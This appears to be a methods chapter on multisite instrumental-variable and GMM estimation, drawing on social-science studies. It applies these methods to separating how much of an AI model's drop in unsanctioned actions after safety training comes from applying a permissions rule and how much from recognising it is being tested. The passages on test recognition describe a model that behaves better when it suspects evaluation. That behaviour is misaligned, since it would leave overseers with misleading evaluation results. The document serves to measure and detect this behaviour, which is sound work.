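Suppose safety training raises rule use by 0.5 in one environment and by 0.2 in another. If applying the rule prevents unsanctioned actions, those actions should fall more in the first environment. With enough environments, a developer can use such differences to separate the effect of the rule from the effect of recognising a test. The instrument is the interaction between intervention and environment. Each environment has its own variable, which equals 1 for runs of the trained checkpoint in that environment and 0 for all other runs. Social scientists developed this method for multisite trials, which repeat one experiment in several places. Here, environments take the place of sites.

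### Housing vouchers and welfare programmes

Kling, Liebman and Katz (2007) studied how a neighbourhood's poverty affects its residents, using Moving to Opportunity, a US experiment that allocated housing vouchers by lottery to families in five cities. One group won a voucher for use in low-poverty neighbourhoods, another won a voucher without that restriction, and a control group won neither. The lottery did not assign families to neighbourhoods, but it changed the poverty of the neighbourhoods they lived in by different amounts in different cities, so the researchers used the interactions of lottery group and city as instruments, two per city and ten in all.

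With neighbourhood poverty as the only mediator, their estimate is essentially the slope of a line through 15 points, one for each group in each city, with each point measured relative to its city's average. Adults' mental health improved more where the lottery reduced poverty more. The slope was −0.62, so a poverty rate 10 percentage points lower went with an improvement of about 0.06 standard deviations.

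Moving might affect people whatever the new neighbourhood is like, so Kling and colleagues added voucher use as a second mediator. The coefficient on poverty became −1.35, while the coefficient on voucher use was −0.17 with a standard error of 0.13. They took this result, along with similar ones for other outcomes, as some evidence that poverty mattered more than the move itself.

Duncan, Morris and Rodrigues (2011), in *Does Money Really Matter?*, applied the same idea to sixteen welfare-to-work programmes with random assignment to estimate how family income affects young children's achievement. Their other two mediators were hours worked and welfare receipt. Neither study listed all of the method's assumptions. Reardon and Raudenbush (2013), in *Under What Assumptions Do Site-by-Treatment Instruments Identify Average Causal Effects?*, knew of no such list and derived one.

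### The regression across environments

Take a single run and, as before, imagine both checkpoints playing it. Let G be the change that training makes to rule use in this run and H the change it makes to recognition. Let B be the effect of applying the rule on the probability of an unsanctioned action, and K the effect of recognising a test. If training has no other route to behaviour and the two effects simply add up, it changes the probability in this run by

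G × B + H × K.

Now average over the runs in environment e. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus a covariance. If the covariances are zero, the total effect τₑ is

τₑ = βₑgₑ + κₑhₑ,

where gₑ and hₑ are the first stages, the average effects of training on rule use and on recognition in that environment, and βₑ and κₑ are the average effects of those two mediators on behaviour there. The developer can estimate τₑ, gₑ and hₑ by comparing the checkpoints. That leaves two unknowns in one equation, and each new environment brings two more unknowns with it.

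Reardon and Raudenbush get round this by writing each environment's mediator effects as an average over all environments plus a deviation:

τₑ = βgₑ + κhₑ + ωₑ, with ωₑ = (βₑ − β)gₑ + (κₑ − κ)hₑ.

This is a regression with one data point per environment. The total effect is the outcome, the two first stages are the predictors, and the average mediator effects β and κ are the slopes. The regression has no intercept because, under the exclusion condition, training cannot change behaviour in an environment where it changes neither mediator. Two-stage least squares with a separate baseline for each environment gives the same estimates if the regression weights each environment by its number of runs times the variance of T. The weights are equal if both checkpoints have the same number of runs in every environment.

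The following invented table shows the changes that training produces in four environments.

| Environment | Rule use | Recognition | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.5 | +0.1 | −0.17 |
| B | +0.4 | +0.3 | −0.18 |
| C | +0.2 | +0.4 | −0.14 |
| D | +0.6 | +0.2 | −0.22 |

The numbers contain no noise, so any two rows are enough. A and B give

0.5β + 0.1κ = −0.17
0.4β + 0.3κ = −0.18.

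Subtracting the lower equation from three times the upper one gives 1.1β = −0.33, so β = −0.30, and then κ = −0.20. These values also fit C and D: 0.2 × (−0.30) + 0.4 × (−0.20) = −0.14, and 0.6 × (−0.30) + 0.2 × (−0.20) = −0.22. With real data, the equations would be slightly inconsistent, and least squares would find the values that fit them best.

On average over the four environments, unsanctioned actions fall by 0.1775. The rule accounts for 0.1275 (72%) of this and recognition for 0.05 (28%). In environment C, recognition accounts for more than half of the fall. A regression that omitted recognition would estimate the rule's effect as −0.39.

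The developer would need many runs to see this. With 100 runs per checkpoint in each environment and rates near 30%, the standard errors would be about 0.11 for β and 0.18 for κ, even if the developer knew the first stages exactly, so the developer could not distinguish an effect of −0.20 from zero. With 1,000 runs, the standard errors would fall to about 0.03 and 0.06.

### The nine assumptions

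Six of the nine assumptions carry over from a trial with one site and one mediator. The multisite design adds the other three, which concern parallel mediators, rank and independence across sites. The full list, translated to model evaluation, follows.

1. Runs do not interfere with one another. If runs share a file system or a memory store, one run may find files that another has altered, and this assumption fails.
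2. Training changes unsanctioned actions only through the listed mediators. If it also makes the model more hesitant, the developer has to measure hesitancy and add it as a third mediator.
3. Each mediator changes in proportion to the intervention. With two checkpoints this holds automatically, because a straight line fits any two points. A developer who compares several amounts of training has to defend it.
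4. The effects of the mediators on behaviour are linear and do not interact. Applying the rule must lower the risk by the same amount whether or not the model has recognised a test. In a run with a 40% risk, however, the rule cannot remove 30 percentage points and recognition another 20.
5. The mediators are parallel, meaning that neither affects the other.
6. Within every environment, the two checkpoints face equally difficult runs. Balance over the whole test suite is not enough.
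7. Within each environment, a mediator's effect does not covary with how much training changes that mediator. When the mediators are yes-or-no variables, the developer can assume instead that there are no defiers.
8. The matrix of first stages has sufficient rank: training moves the mediators in different proportions in different environments.
9. Across environments, the first stages are independent of the mediators' effects on behaviour.

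The choice within the seventh assumption matters because a model may check permissions mainly before steps that look dangerous, which is also where checking helps most. The covariance is then not zero. Raudenbush, Reardon and Nomi (2012), in *Statistical Analysis for Multisite Trials Using Instrumental Variables With Random Coefficients*, describe the same problem among people who decide whether to take part in a programme based on how much they know they would gain from it.

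Assuming no defiers avoids this, but the assumption has to hold for recognition as well as for the rule. It might fail for recognition if training on realistic scenarios makes some tests look more like tests and others less. Under this assumption, the −0.30 would describe runs in which training caused the model to apply the rule, and the −0.20 would describe runs in which training caused it to recognise a test. These may be largely different runs.

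De Chaisemartin and Deeb (2023), in *Estimating and predicting treatment-effect heterogeneity across sites*, propose regressing each site's total effect on its effects on the mediators, but they call the result predictive rather than causal. Sites where a programme moved a mediator more may have had larger effects for some unmeasured reason. Reardon and Raudenbush allow a causal interpretation only when strong theory supports it, because researchers cannot verify from data that the mediators are parallel or that the first stages are independent of the mediator effects. In practice the two positions are close. A developer who cannot argue for these assumptions still learns in which environments the model improved most and what else changed there.

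### When recognition triggers the rule

The parallel-mediators assumption probably failed in both studies that introduced the method. In the housing experiment, the lottery could change a family's neighbourhood only if the family used its voucher, so one mediator affected the other. In the welfare study, Reardon and Raudenbush consider the assumption implausible because hours worked and welfare receipt are both linked to income.

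It could easily fail for an AI model too. A model that suspects a test may begin checking permissions because it expects the testers to look for that. Conversely, a model that checks its permissions may notice that they look contrived and conclude that it is in a test.

Suppose recognising a test raises the probability of applying the rule by 0.5. In environment C, where training raised recognition by 0.4, this would account for the whole observed rise of 0.2 in rule use. Over the four environments, recognition would account for 0.125 of the average rise of 0.425 in rule use. The table would be the same, and the regression would still give −0.30 and −0.20. But the −0.20 would be only the direct effect of recognition. Its total effect, including the effect of the rule use it causes, would be −0.20 + 0.5 × (−0.30) = −0.35.

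The share of the improvement that depends on recognition would be 0.35 × 0.25 = 0.0875 out of 0.1775, or 49% instead of 28%. A developer who assumed parallel mediators would forecast a fall of about 0.13 in a setting where training did not affect recognition, when the actual fall would be only 0.09.

When one mediator affects another, estimating direct effects by regression requires the stronger condition that each direct effect is unrelated to everything upstream of it, including the strength of the link between the mediators. Estimating that link from the same table requires the further assumption that, across environments, training's direct effect on rule use is unrelated to its effect on recognition. Reardon and Raudenbush call this assumption "strong, and generally untenable". A developer would do better to change the signs that an environment is a test and see whether rule use changes.

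### When first stages and mediator effects vary together

Nobody assigns first stages to sites at random. Reardon and Raudenbush imagine a welfare-to-work programme in cities with high and low wages. The programme may raise incomes more in the high-wage cities, but an extra dollar may help children less there because childcare and good schools cost more. The first stage and the mediator's effect would then be negatively correlated.

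Clear permissions could produce a similar problem for a developer. Suppose rule use is the only mediator and there are equal numbers of two kinds of environment. Where permissions are clear, training raises rule use by 0.6, and applying the rule changes the risk of unsanctioned actions by −0.40. Where they are ambiguous, training raises rule use by only 0.2, and the rule's effect is −0.20. Training therefore changes the risk by −0.24 in the clear environments and −0.04 in the ambiguous ones. The rule's average effect is −0.30, but the regression through the origin gives −0.38 because environments with larger first stages have more influence on the slope.

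Other estimators give other answers. Raudenbush and colleagues describe three approaches for multisite trials:

- Computing the ratio in each environment and then averaging gives −0.30.
- Dividing the average change in behaviour by the average change in rule use gives −0.14 ÷ 0.4 = −0.35.
- Using the interactions as instruments gives −0.38.

If the first stages and the effects were independent, all three approaches would give the same estimate apart from noise. Averaging the ratios looks best here only because the invented numbers are exact. In an environment where training raised rule use by 0.02, the ratio would be mostly noise, and weighting the ratios by their precision would again favour environments with large first stages. Of the three approaches, only using interactions as instruments can handle two mediators.

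With two mediators, a dependence that involves one of them distorts the estimates for both. Suppose that in environments A to D the rule's effect is −0.35, −0.30, −0.20 and −0.35, which still averages −0.30, while recognition has an effect of −0.20 everywhere. The changes in unsanctioned actions become −0.195, −0.18, −0.12 and −0.25. The regression now gives −0.37 for the rule and −0.11 for recognition. The estimate for recognition is little more than half its true size, even though recognition's effect is constant. Reardon and Raudenbush derive the general formula, in which each mediator's error depends on four covariances, and conclude that the size and direction of the error will be hard to predict in practice.

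Developers have an advantage over people who run social programmes because they build their own sites. A developer could write several versions of one scenario with identical permissions and randomly vary how prominently each version displays them. Prominence should affect how often the trained model applies the rule, but there is less reason to expect it to affect how much the rule helps when applied. The versions could then count as separate environments, since the method works for any groups within which the comparison between T = 0 and T = 1 is fair. The method could still fail if, for example, a prominent display also helped the model read the permissions correctly.

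### Enough independent variation

To separate the effects of two mediators, the developer needs at least two environments in which training changes them in different proportions. Suppose that recognition always rose by half as much as rule use. Effects of −0.30 for the rule and −0.20 for recognition would produce the same changes in behaviour as effects of −0.40 and zero. The data would determine only the sum β + κ/2, which is −0.40 in both cases. More runs, or more environments with the same proportions, wouldn't separate the two effects.

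Exact proportionality is unlikely, but near-proportionality makes the estimates very imprecise. When Kling and colleagues added voucher use to their regression for adult mental health, the standard error of the poverty coefficient rose from 0.24 to 0.60. Reardon and Raudenbush give a general reason to expect near-proportionality, which is that a programme tends to change all its mediators more where people implement it well. Similarly, safety training may have its largest effect on rule use in scenarios that resemble the training examples, and the model may also be more likely to recognise those scenarios as tests.

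The remedy is to include environments that break the pattern. Some should be realistic and require frequent decisions about permissions, so that training raises rule use with little change in recognition. Others should look artificial and rarely involve permissions. In the example above, training affects recognition relatively more in C and rule use relatively more in A, but including recognition still makes the standard error of the rule's effect about 1.5 times as large.

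The developer may need still more variation across environments if the trained checkpoint has a quirk that lowers unsanctioned actions by the same amount everywhere. Such a quirk acts like a third mediator that training moves by 1 in every environment. The developer can account for it by adding an intercept to the regression, but must then estimate three unknowns. Four environments would provide only one more data point than there are unknowns.

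### Measuring rule use

So far the example has assumed that the developer can count rule use directly. For the permissions rule, the environment could log whether the model looked up the relevant permission before each consequential step. This log would miss cases where the model remembered the permission from earlier in the run, and would wrongly count cases where it looked up the permission but ignored it. A language-model grader could instead read the transcript and judge whether the model applied the rule. The grader could catch cases that the log misses, but would make other mistakes. Neither measure should depend on the outcome, because if the developer counts the rule as applied whenever the model behaved well, the rule will appear to work even if it doesn't.

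Measurement error can distort an ordinary regression more than an instrumental variables analysis. In *Bias and Bias Correction in Multisite Instrumental Variables Analysis*, Reardon, Unlu and colleagues (2014) reanalysed data from Reading First, a US programme that encouraged particular methods of teaching reading. An ordinary regression of pupils' scores on minutes of teaching by these methods gave an estimate of 0.04 points per minute, while two-stage least squares with 18 sites gave 0.40. The researchers think the gap is probably due to unreliable measurement, since one observer had watched each classroom for only one reading session. Random error in the minutes pulls the ordinary regression estimate towards zero, but it averages out in comparisons between groups of schools.

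Errors in a yes-or-no measure do not average out in this way. If a grader misses 20% of the runs in which the model applied the rule and wrongly counts 10% of the others, the measured change in rule use is 1 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.7 times the true change. A rise of 0.5 in rule use is measured as 0.35, and an effect of rule use of −0.30 is estimated as −0.43. But the product of the change and the effect is still −0.15, so the estimate of how much improvement came through the rule remains correct. The same holds with two mediators, provided the error rates are the same for both checkpoints and in every environment.

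Training could easily change the grader's error rates. Suppose it also teaches the model to spell out its permission checks, so that the share the grader misses falls from 40% to 10%. If the model really applied the rule in half the runs in an environment both before and after training, measured rule use would still rise from 0.30 to 0.45. To detect this, the developer could have people label a random sample of runs from each checkpoint in each environment and compare their labels with the grader's.

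### Small first stages and finite-sample bias

Chance affects the first-stage estimates in the regression. If tool errors happen to be common in the trained checkpoint's runs in one environment, measured rule use there will be too low and unsanctioned actions too frequent. The errors in the two estimates are then correlated, which brings back some of the confounding that the instrument was supposed to remove. Statisticians call this finite-sample bias.

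For a single mediator, Reardon and colleagues derive an approximate formula for the total bias:

bias ≈ D/F + V(F − 1)/F.

D is, roughly, the bias from unmeasured confounding in a plain comparison of runs that applied the rule with runs that did not, and D/F is the finite-sample bias. V is the bias that arises when first stages and mediator effects vary together, as in the example with clear and ambiguous permissions, where it was −0.08. F is a measure of the strength of the first stages. When each checkpoint plays half the runs,

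F = 1 + (n/4σ²) × (average first stage² + variance of the first stages),

where n is the number of runs per environment and σ² is the variance of the rule-use measure among runs of one checkpoint in one environment.

With 100 runs per checkpoint in each of A to D and σ² = 0.2, F is about 52, so 2% of the plain comparison's bias remains. If training raised rule use by only 0.1 in every environment, F would be 3.5 and 29% of the bias would remain. A common rule of thumb is that F should be above 10.

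The number of environments does not appear in the formula, because each new environment adds a first stage to estimate. If the developer spread the same 800 runs over 16 environments with similar first stages, F would fall from 52 to about 14. Using many environments with few runs each therefore lowers F, although it makes the estimate of the average total effect more precise. In the Reading First data, for example, F was 3.5 when the researchers used 108 blocks, 8.2 when they merged these into 36, and 17.7 when they merged them further into 18.

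If training raises rule use by a similar amount in every environment, using a separate instrument for each one adds noise and little information. In the weak example, replacing the four instruments with a single one for all environments would raise F from 3.5 to 11. This does not work with two mediators, which need at least two instruments.

When the first stages are estimated from few runs, correcting for sampling error also helps. De Chaisemartin and Deeb estimate how much sampling error contributes to the variation in the predictors and to their covariance with the outcome, and subtract it. In their data, about 200 French job centres each tested a public and a private counselling programme. Regressing the public programme's effects on the private programme's gave a slope of 0.77 before the correction and 1.04 after it. The public programme's estimates were based on about 36 job seekers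 per centre. A developer can usually do many more runs than that, so its correction would be smaller.

More runs reduce D/F but not V. Reardon and colleagues simulated trials with 50 sites, a true average effect of 1 and a correlation of 0.25 between first stages and effects. The estimates were too high by 0.28 on average when F was 10, and still by 0.26 when F was 101. The usual standard errors were also far too small, averaging 0.02 at F = 101, when the standard deviation of the estimates was 0.22. The usual formula treats the mediator's effect as identical at every site. Resampling whole sites, and then observations within them, gave much more accurate standard errors. This resampling is reasonable with 50 sites but hardly possible with four environments.

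The same researchers propose two corrections for V, both based on the shape of the relationship between first stages and total effects. If the mediator's effect is a linear function of the first stage, βₑ = a + b × gₑ, then the total effect is a curve:

τₑ = a × gₑ + b × gₑ².

One correction fits this curve and calculates the average effect as a + b × (average first stage). In the example with clear and ambiguous permissions, the curve through the two points has a = −0.10 and b = −0.50. The corrected estimate is −0.10 − 0.50 × 0.4 = −0.30, which is the true average. The other correction uses the same curve to estimate the bias of two-stage least squares and subtracts it.

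In simulations where F was 26 and the standard deviation of the first stages equaled their average, the two corrections reduced a bias of 0.27 to 0.04 and 0.002. When F was 10 and the standard deviation was a fifth of the average, they did worse than ordinary two-stage least squares. In the four-environment example the standard deviation is about a third of the average, so a developer with similar data would need a large F before relying on the corrections.

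A Tennessee experiment on class sizes shows that the correction can matter in practice. It covered 79 schools and had an F-statistic above 1,000, so finite-sample bias was negligible. With two-stage least squares, the estimated effect of removing one pupil from a class was a 0.71-point increase in reading scores, while the corrected estimates were 0.96 and 0.97. Removing one pupil appeared to help most in schools where the experiment had reduced class sizes least, although the confidence intervals overlapped considerably.

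Both corrections are for a single mediator. If the intervention acts through both rule use and recognition, the curve would include the product gₑ × hₑ. That term could arise because the effect of rule use varies with the first stage for recognition, or because the effect of recognition varies with the first stage for rule use. The developer cannot tell which from the total effects alone, and so would need a further assumption to correct either estimate.

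## Combining environments with the generalised method of moments

When a developer tests both checkpoints in several environments, each environment gives an estimate of the rule's effect. The generalised method of moments (GMM), which the economist Lars Peter Hansen proposed in 1982, combines these estimates into one and shows whether they differ by more than chance would explain. Medical researchers face the same task when they use genetic variants as instruments for a risk factor such as body fat. *Estimating Structural Mean Models with Multiple Instrumental Variables* (Clarke, Palmer and Windmeijer, 2015) explains that a single variant accounts for only a small part of the variation in the risk factor, so researchers use several to get a more precise estimate.

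### Instrument conditions as moment conditions

GMM expresses independence and exclusion in one equation:

E[Z(Y − Xb)] = 0.

E is the average over all the runs the developer could do. Y is the unsanctioned action, X is the cause under study (here rule use, called M in earlier sections), and b is a candidate value for the effect of X. Z is the instrument. The instrument for environment e equals ½ in runs of the trained checkpoint in that environment, −½ in runs of the earlier checkpoint there, and 0 in all other runs.

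Y − Xb is what remains of the outcome after subtracting the effect that b attributes to the rule. If b is the true effect, the remainder has the same average for both checkpoints, so the positive and negative products cancel. If b is wrong, some of the rule's effect stays in the remainder, and the averages differ because the trained checkpoint applies the rule more often. For environment e the condition simplifies to

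τₑ − b gₑ = 0,

where τₑ is again the total effect and gₑ the first stage. With one environment, the solution is the ratio estimator, τₑ ÷ gₑ. Relevance ensures that there is only one solution: if gₑ were zero, b would drop out of the equation.

### Estimation step by step

Three environments give three equations for one unknown, b. With real data, no value of b will satisfy all three exactly, so GMM estimates b as the value that comes closest to doing so.

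1. Replace each average over possible runs with the average over actual runs. This gives a list of sample moments, m(b), which change as b changes.
2. Choose a weighting matrix W, which sets how much a departure from zero counts in each moment.
3. Find the b that minimises m(b)ᵀ W m(b). If W has zeros off its diagonal, this is a weighted sum of the squared moments.
4. Use this first estimate to calculate Y − Xb for every run, and from these residuals estimate how noisy each moment is and how the moments vary together. Invert that covariance matrix to get a new W, and minimise again.

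If all the moment conditions hold, the estimate approaches the same value as the number of runs grows, whatever the choice of W. The choice affects only the precision, and the weights in the fourth step give the smallest variance in large samples. When there are exactly as many conditions as unknowns, the weights don't affect the estimate, because some b sets every sample moment to zero.

Two-stage least squares is the version that stops after the third step with W = (ZᵀZ/n)⁻¹, where Z now contains all the instruments and n is the number of runs. With the instruments above, this weights each environment by its number of runs, regardless of how noisy its outcomes are. Long and colleagues note that these weights are efficient if the error is independent of the instruments. It often isn't for a yes-or-no outcome, because the variance depends on how often the outcome occurs. An outcome that occurs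 in 5% of runs has a variance of 0.0475, and one that occurs in 50% has a variance of 0.25. If two such environments have equal numbers of runs and equal first stages, two-stage least squares would weight them equally, while the two-step weights would give the environment with the 5% rate about five times as much influence.

Two-step GMM suits this design because combinations of checkpoint and environment sort observations into separate groups. With instruments of this kind, it is as precise in large samples as any estimator can be without further assumptions, according to a 1987 result by Gary Chamberlain that Clarke and colleagues cite.

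### Three environments and the J statistic

The following numbers are invented. Each change in unsanctioned actions has a standard error of 0.03, which requires about 470 runs per checkpoint when the rates are near 30%. We assume for now that the first stages are known exactly.

| Environment | Change in rule use | Change in unsanctioned actions | Estimated effect | Standard error | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
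| Files | +0.60 | −0.180 | −0.30 | 0.05 | 400 |
| E-mail | +0.30 | −0.102 | −0.34 | 0.10 | 100 |
| Payments | +0.15 | −0.030 | −0.20 | 0.20 | 25 |

Each weight is 1 divided by the squared standard error. With these weights, the quantity that GMM minimises is

400(−0.30 − b)² + 100(−0.34 − b)² + 25(−0.20 − b)²,

and the minimum is at the weighted average:

(400 × −0.30 + 100 × −0.34 + 25 × −0.20) ÷ 525 = −0.303.

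The standard error is 1 ÷ √525, or 0.044, only slightly smaller than with the files environment alone. Two-stage least squares gives the same answer here because the noise is equal in all three environments.

At the minimum, b = −0.303, the three terms are 0.003, 0.138 and 0.264. Their sum, 0.41, is the J statistic, also called the Sargan–Hansen statistic. If all the moment conditions hold, J follows a chi-squared distribution in large samples, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of conditions minus the number of unknowns, here 3 − 1 = 2. Chance alone would produce a value of at least 0.41 about 82% of the time, so the environments agree well.

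Suppose the estimate from the payments environment had been −0.90. The combined estimate would move only to −0.336, because payments has little weight, but J would rise to about 8.5. That is above the 5% cutoff of 5.99 for 2 degrees of freedom, and a J this large would occur by chance only 1.4% of the time if the model were correct. The developer should then doubt the model behind the combined estimate.

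The test is not very sensitive, though. With the other two estimates unchanged, J would stay below the cutoff for any payments estimate between about −0.80 and +0.19. A low J can also be misleading when every environment has the same error. The later section on checking the exclusion condition covers this problem.

### Why the estimates might disagree

A high J does not identify which instrument is invalid. *Optimal Instrument Selection using Bayesian Model Averaging* (2018) describes Sargan's version of the test as assessing whether at least one instrument is invalid, and says that a test that identified the invalid one would be more useful. In the example, the payments environment could be valid even though its estimate differs from the other two. Training might have made the model more hesitant in the other two environments, making both of their estimates wrong by similar amounts.

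It is also possible that every instrument is valid and the rule's effect differs between environments. Clarke and colleagues use the J test to check the assumption that the effect is the same at every value of the instrument.

An effect can be the same across environments on one scale and differ on another. Suppose that applying the rule halves the risk everywhere, from 20% to 10% in one environment and from 60% to 30% in another. As differences, the effects are −0.10 and −0.30, and with enough runs the J test would reject a common effect. GMM can instead estimate a common risk ratio r, using a condition that Clarke and colleagues give for such models. It replaces Y − Xb with Y ÷ r in runs that apply the rule and with Y in runs that don't. At r = 0.5, this doubles the observed risk in runs with the rule, which gives the risk they would have had without it, so both environments fit. A developer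 could reasonably try both scales if the registered plan names the main one.

Wrong weights can also make J too high. In *Two-Sample IV*, Kasenally, Guan and Windmeijer (2026) simulated 10,000 datasets in which all the conditions held but the variance of the noise differed between observations. A 5% test that assumed constant noise variance rejected 13.7% of the time, while the version with two-step weights rejected 5.3%.

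Their paper addresses a situation that developers may well meet, in which the outcome and the cause come from different samples. For example, a program might detect unsanctioned actions cheaply in one large batch of runs, while people label rule use in a smaller batch. The developer needs only the estimated changes in each batch and their variances. In environment e, the variance of the moment is then

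variance of the estimated τₑ + b² × variance of the estimated gₑ.

If each change in rule use in the example also had a standard error of 0.03, the J of 8.5 would fall to about 7.6. When both measures come from the same runs, their errors are correlated, so the formula also needs a covariance term.

### Using changes in variability: the Causal Dantzig

The methods so far rely on instruments that change the average of X, but environments can also change how much X varies. For example, a permissions tool could send the model reminders at regular intervals in one version of a scenario and at irregular intervals in another, so that the number of permission checks varies more from run to run in the second version but has the same average. Two-stage least squares would fail because it would divide by the difference in average checks between the two versions, which is zero.

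Rothenhäusler, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2017), in *Causal Dantzig*, proposed an estimator for such cases. (The name comes from the Dantzig selector, an earlier method for regressions with many variables.) Let X be the number of checks in a run minus its average, and measure Y relative to its average too. The model is Y = Xb + error, where the error contains unrecorded difficulty. Multiplying by X and averaging gives

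E[XY] = b E[X²] + c,

where c is the hidden covariance between X and the error. Ordinary regression assumes that c is zero. The Causal Dantzig assumes only that c is the same in both environments, so that subtracting one equation from the other removes it:

b = (E[XY] in environment 1 − E[XY] in environment 2) ÷ (E[X²] in environment 1 − E[X²] in environment 2).

With invented numbers, let E[X²] be 0.4 in the first environment and 0.9 in the second, and let E[XY] be −0.02 and −0.17. The estimate is

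(−0.02 + 0.17) ÷ (0.4 − 0.9) = −0.30.

Ordinary regression would give −0.02 ÷ 0.4 = −0.05 in the first environment and −0.17 ÷ 0.9 = −0.19 in the second. Both understate the benefit of checking because difficult runs involve both more checks and more misbehaviour (c = 0.1). The distortion is smaller in the second environment, where the reminders cause more of the variation in checks.

The assumption about c is a strong one. Suppose the hidden covariance falls from 0.1 to 0 in the second environment. E[XY] there becomes −0.27, and the estimate becomes

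(−0.02 + 0.27) ÷ (0.4 − 0.9) = −0.50.

The error is the difference in hidden covariance divided by the difference in E[X²], or 0.1 ÷ −0.5 = −0.20. This could happen if the developer, trying to run a cleaner experiment, used software to set the number of checks at random in the second environment. The number of checks would then be unrelated to difficulty, and ordinary regression in that environment alone would correctly give −0.30. But the Causal Dantzig requires an environment that adds variation to X while leaving the existing influences on X in place. Rothenhäusler and colleagues call this an additive intervention.

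The exclusion condition also applies, so the environments can't be an easy and a hard scenario. A yes-or-no variable for rule use is also a poor fit, because independent noise can't be added to a variable that takes only two values. A count of checks or a graded score is more suitable. The method is most useful when the source of the extra variation wasn't recorded. If the developer had logged the reminders, it could use them as ordinary instruments and wouldn't need to assume a constant c.

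It has two advantages in return. Random errors in counting the checks cancel out if they have the same variance in both environments, because they add the same amount to each E[X²]. Two environments can also be enough to estimate the effects of several causes, because E[X²] becomes a matrix that has an entry for every pair of causes. Rothenhäusler and colleagues simulated three candidate causes in two environments with 1,000 observations each. Only the second cause had an effect, which was 1, and the estimates were −0.04, 1.00 and 0.03. In principle, a developer could estimate the effects of rule use and recognition from two versions of a scenario if the versions changed the variability of both and graded measures of both existed.

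Fan, Fang and colleagues (2023) object in *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares* that the Causal Dantzig depends on restrictive structure, which an expert must verify first. The objection seems right for evaluation environments, where the frequency of tool errors might easily change along with whatever the developer meant to change. But their alternative assumes that the error term averages zero given the true causes, which rules out the confounding that a developer would use instruments to avoid.

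### The generalised and hybrid estimators

Long and colleagues showed that the Causal Dantzig is itself a GMM estimator. Let Z be a variable that identifies the environment, shifted so that its average is zero. The condition is

E[ZX(Y − Xb)] = 0.

The average of X(Y − Xb) is the hidden covariance c, which may be nonzero but must not vary with Z. This condition differs from the usual instrument condition only by the extra factor of X.

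In this form, called the generalised Causal Dantzig, Z can be continuous, such as a score from 0 to 1 for how irregular the reminders are. For one cause X, one outcome Y and one environment variable Z, the estimate is the sum of ZXY over all runs divided by the sum of ZX². With more than two environments, the two-step weights combine the moment conditions. In one simulation of 200 observations, the median width of the confidence interval for the one real effect was 0.39 using two environment variables together, compared with 0.63 and 3.91 using each alone.

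The hybrid estimator imposes both sets of conditions, so it can use changes in the average and the variability of X.

| Estimator | What must differ between environments | Hidden covariance of X with the error |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage least squares | Average of X | May differ |
| Causal Dantzig | E[X²], between two environments | Must be the same |
| Generalised Causal Dantzig | E[X²], across any number of environments or a continuous scale | Must be the same |
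| Hybrid | Average of X or E[X²] | Must be the same |

When there are several causes, the differences must also be varied enough to separate the effect of each cause, as in the previous section. All four estimators need the exclusion condition.

Long and colleagues compared the methods on measurements of signalling molecules in individual cells, where each environment was a chemical treatment aimed at one molecule. One treatment sharply reduced the average level of the molecule PIP2 but barely changed its variability. The ordinary instrumental-variables estimate of PIP2's effect on another molecule was 0.42, with a 95% interval from 0.40 to 0.45. The Causal Dantzig gave 1.88, with an interval from −5.46 to 9.21. The hybrid gave 0.43 because its weights in effect excluded the uninformative moment conditions, as efficient weights should.

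A second case is less reassuring. For the effect of a molecule called MEK on one called RAF, the ordinary estimate was 0.60 (0.58 to 0.62), the Causal Dantzig estimate was 0.94 (0.87 to 1.00) and the hybrid estimate was 0.63 (0.62 to 0.65). Long and colleagues point out that all three methods found an effect, but the first two intervals are far apart, so the two sets of conditions probably don't both hold. The hybrid's narrow interval doesn't show this conflict. A developer who uses the hybrid should report the separate estimates and J alongside it.

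Estimates that rely on variability also tend to need more data. Rothenhäusler and colleagues simulated an instrument that clearly shifted the average of X. With 20 observations per environment, the Causal Dantzig had a mean squared error of 0.46, compared with 0.07 for ordinary instrumental variables. With 100 observations, both had an error of 0.01.

### Weak instruments

An instrument is weak when its first stage is small compared with the noise in the first-stage estimate. The ratio estimator then divides one noisy number by another whose true value might be close to zero. The result doesn't follow a bell curve, so the usual interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate can be badly wrong.

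The previous section's rule of thumb, that the first-stage F-statistic should exceed 10, comes from a 1997 paper by Douglas Staiger and James Stock, according to *A statistician's guide to weak-instrument-robust inference in instrumental variables regression* (Londschien, 2025). For one instrument and one cause, an expected F of at least 10 means that a nominal 95% interval contains the true effect at least 85% of the time in large samples. Researchers often apply the same threshold to several instruments, where the guarantee needn't hold.

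The Anderson–Rubin method, from 1949, tests for each candidate b whether the moments τₑ − b gₑ all average zero. The confidence set contains every b that the test does not reject. The method does not divide by the first stage, and the test is valid however weak the instruments are, because at the true effect the moments average zero even if training does not change rule use.

Suppose training raises rule use by only 0.05 and lowers unsanctioned actions by 0.03, each with a standard error of 0.03 and with independent errors. F is (0.05 ÷ 0.03)², or 2.8. The ratio is −0.60, and the usual interval runs from about −1.97 to 0.77. The Anderson–Rubin set contains every b for which

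(−0.03 − 0.05b)² ≤ 3.84 × (0.03² + 0.03²b²),

and this inequality holds for every number. The data can't rule out a first stage of zero, so they can't rule out any effect. *Profiled Anderson–Rubin Test* (2026) cites earlier proofs that valid confidence sets may have to be unbounded in such cases. A method that always returns a finite interval will therefore sometimes be wrong more often than it claims. With a first stage of 0.15 instead, F would be 25, and the set would run from −0.67 to 0.20, close to the usual interval of −0.60 to 0.20.

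With more instruments than causes, the Anderson–Rubin set has an odd property, which the three-environment example shows. With the first stages treated as known again, its statistic at a candidate b is

J + 525(b − combined estimate)²,

and b belongs to the set if this is below 7.81, the 5% cutoff on 3 degrees of freedom.

| Payments estimate | J | Combined estimate | Anderson–Rubin set |
|---|---|---|---|
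| −0.20 | 0.4 | −0.303 | −0.42 to −0.18 |
| −0.80 | 5.9 | −0.331 | −0.39 to −0.27 |
| −0.90 | 8.5 | −0.336 | Empty |

As the environments disagree more, the set gets narrower, and eventually no value of b passes. Londschien explains that this happens because the test checks the model's other assumptions as well as b, so a little misspecification makes the interval look more precise. A developer who gets a surprisingly narrow Anderson–Rubin set should check J before trusting it. The conditional likelihood-ratio test, which Londschien also describes, subtracts the J component and adjusts the cutoff for the strength of the instruments.

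Londschien recommends using methods that work for both weak and strong instruments, rather than checking the F-statistic before choosing a method. *Double Machine Learning for Static Panel Data with Instrumental Variables* (2026) likewise prefers Anderson–Rubin tests and warns that conventional tests can be unreliable even when instruments look strong.

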